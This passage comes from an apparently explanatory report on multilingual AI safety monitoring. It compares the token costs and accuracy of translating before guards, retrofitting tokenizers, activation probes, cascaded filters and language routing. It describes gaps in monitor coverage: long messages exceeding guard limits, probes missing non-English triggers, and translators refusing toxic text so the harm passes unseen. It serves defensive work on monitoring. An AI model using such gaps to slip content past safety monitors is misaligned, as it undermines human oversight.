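At *r* = 5, the right-hand side is 2.25, so translation saves money with three or more monitors. At *r* = 1.82, it is 7.1, so at least eight monitors are needed. Policy prompts cost the same with or without translation, so they don't affect the result. The right-hand side is always above 1, so translating for a single monitor never saves money at these prices.

In the November 2026 price lists that Arimbur and colleagues collected for seven models, output costs three to eight times as much as input, not always four. The table uses their ratios for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Its last column shows the highest per-token price at which a separate translator would break even with only one monitor, if the translator's output also cost four times its input.

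| Language | *r* | Monitors needed, output at 3× | At 4× | At 8× | Break-even translator price, as a share of the monitor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.57 | 9 | 10 | 17 | 10% |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14% |
| Meitei (Bengali script) | 3.07 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 29% |
| Odia | 5.01 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 45% |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 13.72 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 72% |

Few systems have eight monitors, but several monitors often read the same message. In a system with an input filter, a reasoning monitor and an output filter, all three read the user's message, while only the output filter reads the reply. At *r* = 5, translating a message that would take 100 tokens in English lowers the cost from 1,500 to 1,200. Translating a reply that would take 400 tokens in English raises it from 2,000 to 4,000. The operator would save most by translating only the message.

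A small dedicated translator makes the method much more practical. At a tenth of the monitor's price, it would pay for itself in every language in the table even with only one monitor, though only just in Hindi. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a real system that comes close to this, in which a translator of about 0.7 billion parameters feeds a guard of 3 billion. If cost per token is proportional to size, the translator costs 23% as much as the guard, and it would break even with one monitor in Odia and two in Marathi. A separate translator usually has its own tokenizer, so its token ratio for a language may be higher or lower than the monitor's.

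Translation can be worthwhile even when it costs more, because it lets more content fit in the monitor's context window. At *r* = 5, five times as much content fits in translation, provided the translator can handle a text that long.

Translation adds delay because the translator generates one token at a time. At 10 milliseconds per token, a 400-token translation takes four seconds. A guard meant to stop a harmful reply partway through would have to wait for each piece of the translation.

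### What gets lost in translation

The broadest test of accuracy favours translating. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta tested ways to detect toxic comments in 17 languages. They compared the best pairing of a translator and an English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text but had been trained on a different kind of data. Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages where this comparison was possible. Part of that lead may come from having more pairings to choose from, but translation still did better in 12 of the 16 when the same multilingual classifier read both the original and the translation. Where a classifier trained on the same kind of data was available, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

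Translation improved accuracy more in languages with more text online and better machine translation. High token ratios are most common in languages with little text online, so translation tends to save the most money in the languages where it improves accuracy least.

General language models also sometimes refused to translate toxic text, so the classifier never saw it. After the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on translation, refusals fell in every language and classification improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of available text. An operator who uses a general model to translate should check for refusals and send the original messages to another monitor, because a refusal looks like harmless English.

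Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked models to identify hateful memes in six languages, with captions either in the original language or translated by Google Translate, and report that translation lowered every model's scores. In one Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel, someone makes a complaint that Arabic speakers would take as harmless exaggeration. A model flagged the literal English translation, "You made me hate girls", as hate speech. Translation from Bengali instead turned sarcastic attacks into bland statements that went unflagged.

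Lost meaning probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Native speakers gave the German-to-English translations full marks for meaning, yet Wang and colleagues report lower scores for those translated captions too. They translated only the captions, not any words inside the images, so the models had to combine two languages. Translating a plain text message would not create this mix.

The two studies also compared translation with different monitors of the original text. Most of Meta's classifiers were small and often weak in the original language, while Wang and colleagues used large general models that could already handle it. Translation seems to help when the monitor handles the language poorly and to hurt when it handles it well.

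Mixed-language text is hard to monitor both in its original form and in translation. In *Going PLACES* (2026), one filter passed about a quarter of the mixed-language prompts that it flagged when they were translated into English. But *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists mixed-language and dialect text among the kinds most likely to change meaning in translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), on Singapore's English-based creole, warns that translation may lose toxicity that is implied or depends on context.

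X-Guard detects the language of each message and translates non-English messages into English before the guard checks them. It was 97.2% accurate on 500 English texts and 70.4% accurate on versions of them in 132 languages. Its developers, Upadhayay and Behzadan, traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They had built the translator by training an existing model, which covered about 50 languages, to handle more. It scored 39.7 out of 100 on the original languages and 19.1 on the added ones, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

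The test texts were also Google translations, which X-Guard then translated back, so some of the 27-point drop may come from the test itself. But real messages could be harder, because machine-translated tests contain little native slang, which Upadhayay and Behzadan say X-Guard has trouble with. They also compared X-Guard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text, in seven languages besides English. Each model led by more than 12 points in at least one of them. On 100 prompts that mixed several languages, X-Guard was 83% accurate and Llama Guard 62%.

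Developers can instead translate the training data once and run the guard on every message in its original language. Bansal and Mishra did this for CREST's 13 training languages. This adds no translation cost or delay per message, and a bad translation affects a training example rather than a safety check. It doesn't reduce the number of tokens, however, so it works best with a base model whose tokenizer already produces fairly even token counts across languages.

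### Changing the tokenizer

A tokenizer with more vocabulary entries for a language needs fewer tokens to encode text in that language, without the risk of translation errors. This can lower even the most extreme ratios. Santali needs 13.72 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer but only 1.81 times as many with Sarvam-30B's. Sarvam-30B's ratios range from 1.21 to 2.50 across all 25 Indian language-script pairs that Arimbur and colleagues measured.

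When a tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed number of entries, using more of them for some languages leaves fewer for others. Sarvam-1 has only about 68,000 entries. It lowers the ratio for Bengali to 1.11 but does badly on Urdu and other languages in Arabic script. Its ratio for Hindi typed in Latin letters and mixed with English is 1.49, compared with 1.28 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. An operator in India who chose Sarvam-1 for its low Hindi ratio could therefore pay more to monitor the many users who type this way.

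A larger vocabulary eases this conflict but uses more memory. Kamali (2026), in *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, estimates that adding 4,000 entries for each of 340 languages would take more than a million new entries. If each entry had a vector of 1,024 numbers, the vectors alone would hold about 1.4 billion parameters, more than all of HaloGuard. But this estimate assumes that languages share no entries, and Sarvam-30B covers its 25 Indian pairs with 262,144 entries in total. Gemma 4 has about as many, and Somide found that the average tokens-per-word premium for African languages is 2.38 with its tokenizer, compared with 3.31 with GPT-4's.

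A large vocabulary probably slows down a guard less than a chatbot. A chatbot has to score every entry in the vocabulary each time it writes a token, and Kamali points out that this slows it down. A guard that only classifies text skips this step because it doesn't write tokens. It only looks up the vector for each token it reads, which takes little computation however many entries there are.

Developers can also extend an existing guard's vocabulary to cover a neglected language better. They train a tokenizer on that language, add its most useful tokens to the vocabulary, and give each one a starting vector, such as the average of the vectors for the fragments it replaces. They then train the guard on ordinary text in that language until it learns to use the new tokens, and train it again on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

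If a guard with Qwen2.5's tokenizer split Odia as efficiently as Sarvam-30B does, its Odia-to-English token ratio would fall from 9.73 to 1.43. It would process 85% fewer tokens for each Odia message, and a 1,024-token window would hold the equivalent of 716 English tokens instead of 105.

The main risk is to accuracy, because the guard has never seen the new tokens and has to relearn words it could previously read in pieces. Kamali argues that a separate vocabulary for each language also weakens the shared representations that let a model apply what it learns in one language to another. CREST depends on this transfer for most of its 100 languages. No published study seems to have measured a guard's accuracy before and after retrofitting, so developers would have to test the old languages as well as the new one. Retrofitting also requires access to the guard's weights, which customers of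 a hosted service don't have.

Reading raw bytes removes the vocabulary, but it is a poor way to save computation. When a model reads bytes one by one, its sequences are always at least as long as a byte-level tokenizer's. English would need about four times as many steps as it does now, and Hindi would need about three times as many as English, a worse ratio than under GPT-4o's tokenizer. The highest ratios would fall, but mainly because English would need more steps. Byte models handle typing errors and unusual spellings better, but Kamali notes that developers have to train them from scratch.

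Arimbur and colleagues also note, citing earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues, that fewer tokens do not by themselves make a better model. Kamali gives the example of the Turkish word *evlerden*, "from the houses". A tokenizer can split it into three tokens either as *ev·ler·den*, which keeps "house", the plural and "from" intact, or as *ev·lerd·en*, which cuts across them.

It isn't clear how much such splits matter. Arimbur and colleagues found that in Hindi and Marathi, at most 35% of the cuts that any tested tokenizer made inside words fell at the boundary between two meaningful parts. But Kamali also cites a study of 70 languages in which matching these boundaries explained little of the difference in model performance. A developer who adopts a new tokenizer can count on lower costs and better coverage, but has to measure accuracy separately.

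### Probes

A probe avoids the monitor's tokenizer by reading numbers that the main model has already computed. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

P(harmful) = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns the total into a probability. This takes very little computation compared with running a second language model.

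Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also tests a combination of the two, in which the probe's score is used if it is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads only the uncertain cases in between. This combination did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

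Cutting the cost to one fiftieth matters more than most token ratios. Checking a message with *r* = 5 then costs a tenth of what checking an English message cost before. It still costs five times as much as checking the English version, but the difference in money is small.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts made more mistakes on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. Because the same text takes more tokens in Odia than in English, a probe trained on short prompts could start making more mistakes on shorter texts in Odia.

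Some probes average their scores over a short run of tokens so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm, but this could also work less well in languages that need more tokens. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs averages over ten tokens, which is about eight words of English. At *r* = 5, ten tokens hold as much content as one or two English words, so one unusual word could dominate the average. Developers could test a longer run for such languages by measuring false alarms on harmless text.

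What a probe learns to detect is also uncertain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites work in which probes for malicious inputs relied on typical phrasing and trigger words, and failed on new kinds of text. A probe that had learned English trigger words might miss the same request in Hausa, even if the main model processed it correctly.

Not every operator can use a probe. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that methods requiring access to a model's internals don't always work for systems built on another company's API. A probe is also specific to one exact version of a model, according to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). After an update, the developer would have to retest it in every language it is meant to cover.

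### Cheap first filters and language routing

An operator without access to activations can still put a small guard model in front of a large one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a version of Anthropic's system that did this before the company added probes. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The average check therefore cost about 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 times as much as a check by the larger classifier alone.

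Both stages process more tokens in a language with a high ratio, so the relative cost stays at *r* if the first filter passes on the same share of messages in every language. But if it passes on 30% of messages in a language with *r* = 3, perhaps because it is less accurate in that language, an average check costs 3 × (1/3 + 0.30) = 1.90, or 4.4 times as much as in English.

The effect is stronger when the first stage is a nearly free probe, because almost all the cost then comes from the messages it passes on. With the same figures, the language would cost nine times as much to monitor as English. An operator should therefore track the share of messages that reach the second stage in each language. A high share wastes money if the messages are harmless, while a low share can mean that the first stage is missing harmful messages, which then never reach the second.

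An operator could keep several guards and route text to one of them by language. For each language, it would exclude the guards that detect too little harm, then choose the one whose price per token multiplied by *r* is lowest. On Hindi text, a guard with GPT-4o's tokenizer processes about a third as many tokens as one with Qwen2.5's, so it would be cheaper even at twice the price per token.

The router has to identify the language correctly, which is difficult for short messages and for Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters. A wrong guess could send the text to a guard that can't handle its language. A cautious operator would send uncertain cases to a general multilingual guard and set each guard's threshold separately, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from every guard. Wang and colleagues recommend combining small local models, which can learn slang, with a large general one.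 Upadhayay and Behzadan similarly suggest routing text to specialized translators.

### Budgets based on content

An operator can even out coverage without changing any model by multiplying the token limit for each language by *r*, the ratio of its token count to English for the same content. At *r* = 5, a language needs a limit of 5,120 tokens to fit as much content as 1,024 English tokens. If the guard can't read that much at once, the operator can use sliding windows and multiply their overlap by *r* if the window is large enough. The same adjustment works for a limit on reasoning tokens.

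Sampling involves a harder choice. Suppose an operator receives 5,000 messages in English and 5,000 in a language with *r* = 5. Each would take 100 tokens in English, there is no policy prompt, and the budget is one million tokens:

| Rule | English messages checked | Other messages checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the budget for each language | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Same share of messages in each language | 1,667 | 1,667 | 3,333 |

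Equal coverage cuts the number of messages checked by 44%. Checking every message would take three million tokens. An operator with a fixed budget has to decide whether equal coverage is worth checking fewer messages. That also depends on how common harm is in each language and how well the monitor detects it. A cheap first filter makes the choice easier because it can check every message at a much lower cost.

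These adjustments need an accurate ratio, and one figure per language isn't enough. Under the same tokenizer, *r* can differ by a factor of three between formal Hindi and Hindi written in Latin letters. The operator could measure *r* for each combination of language and script on a sample of its own messages, and measure it again whenever the monitor's tokenizer changes.

Billing by the character would change which languages cost more, but it wouldn't make prices equal. A provider could instead charge the same for equal content by dividing its token price for each language by that language's *r*. Suppose 5% of the content it checks is in a language that needs five times as many tokens as English (*r* = 5), and the rest is in English. The average piece of content would then take 1.2 times as many tokens as it would in English, so English customers would have to pay 20% more for the provider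 to cover its costs. Customers would also have a reason to mislabel their text as a language with a bigger discount, unless the provider detected the language itself.

### Publishing results by language

Customers can choose a fairer monitor only if they know how it treats their language. The token ratio is the easiest figure to publish, since a provider only has to run its tokenizer over a public set of translations. For a closed tokenizer, outsiders have to rely on a counting service, as Serval did with Claude. A provider could also publish the share of messages in each language that its monitor cut short or skipped.

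Evaluations need to report both missed harm and false alarms, because a guard can reduce one by increasing the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports the two separately for each language. Measuring these rates precisely takes many examples. If a guard catches 90 of 100 harmful examples, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Reducing it to two points takes nearly 900 examples, and few languages have that many written by native speakers.

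At a summit in India in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two pledges concerns performance across languages and cultures. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call its requirement to carry out multilingual evaluations clear but nonbinding. To keep the evaluations from becoming a formality, they want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let independent researchers test the models. They also warn that tests translated from English miss local needs, such as answers to Indian users' questions about tuberculosis.

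The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, gives more detailed advice in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers tests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends reporting results by language and, where relevant, by dialect or script, instead of giving one overall score. Since no one can test 7,000 languages fully, it proposes full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for languages with little text. Tests for ways around the safeguards should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any of them.

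The Forum also says developers should check automated judges in each language before relying on them. It cites joint testing led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The automated judges' results differed from human experts' in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A company that used such a judge to measure its monitor could publish a wrong detection rate for Telugu.

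The Frontier Model Forum's brief advises testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure could come from either the model or the filters around it. The brief does not mention token counts, but following this advice would help to reveal their effects. A guard might recognise harm in every short Odia prompt but miss it in the product, where long messages exceed the guard's token limit. To find such failures, the product tests would have to include texts of realistic length in each language, with the harmful part sometimes near the end.
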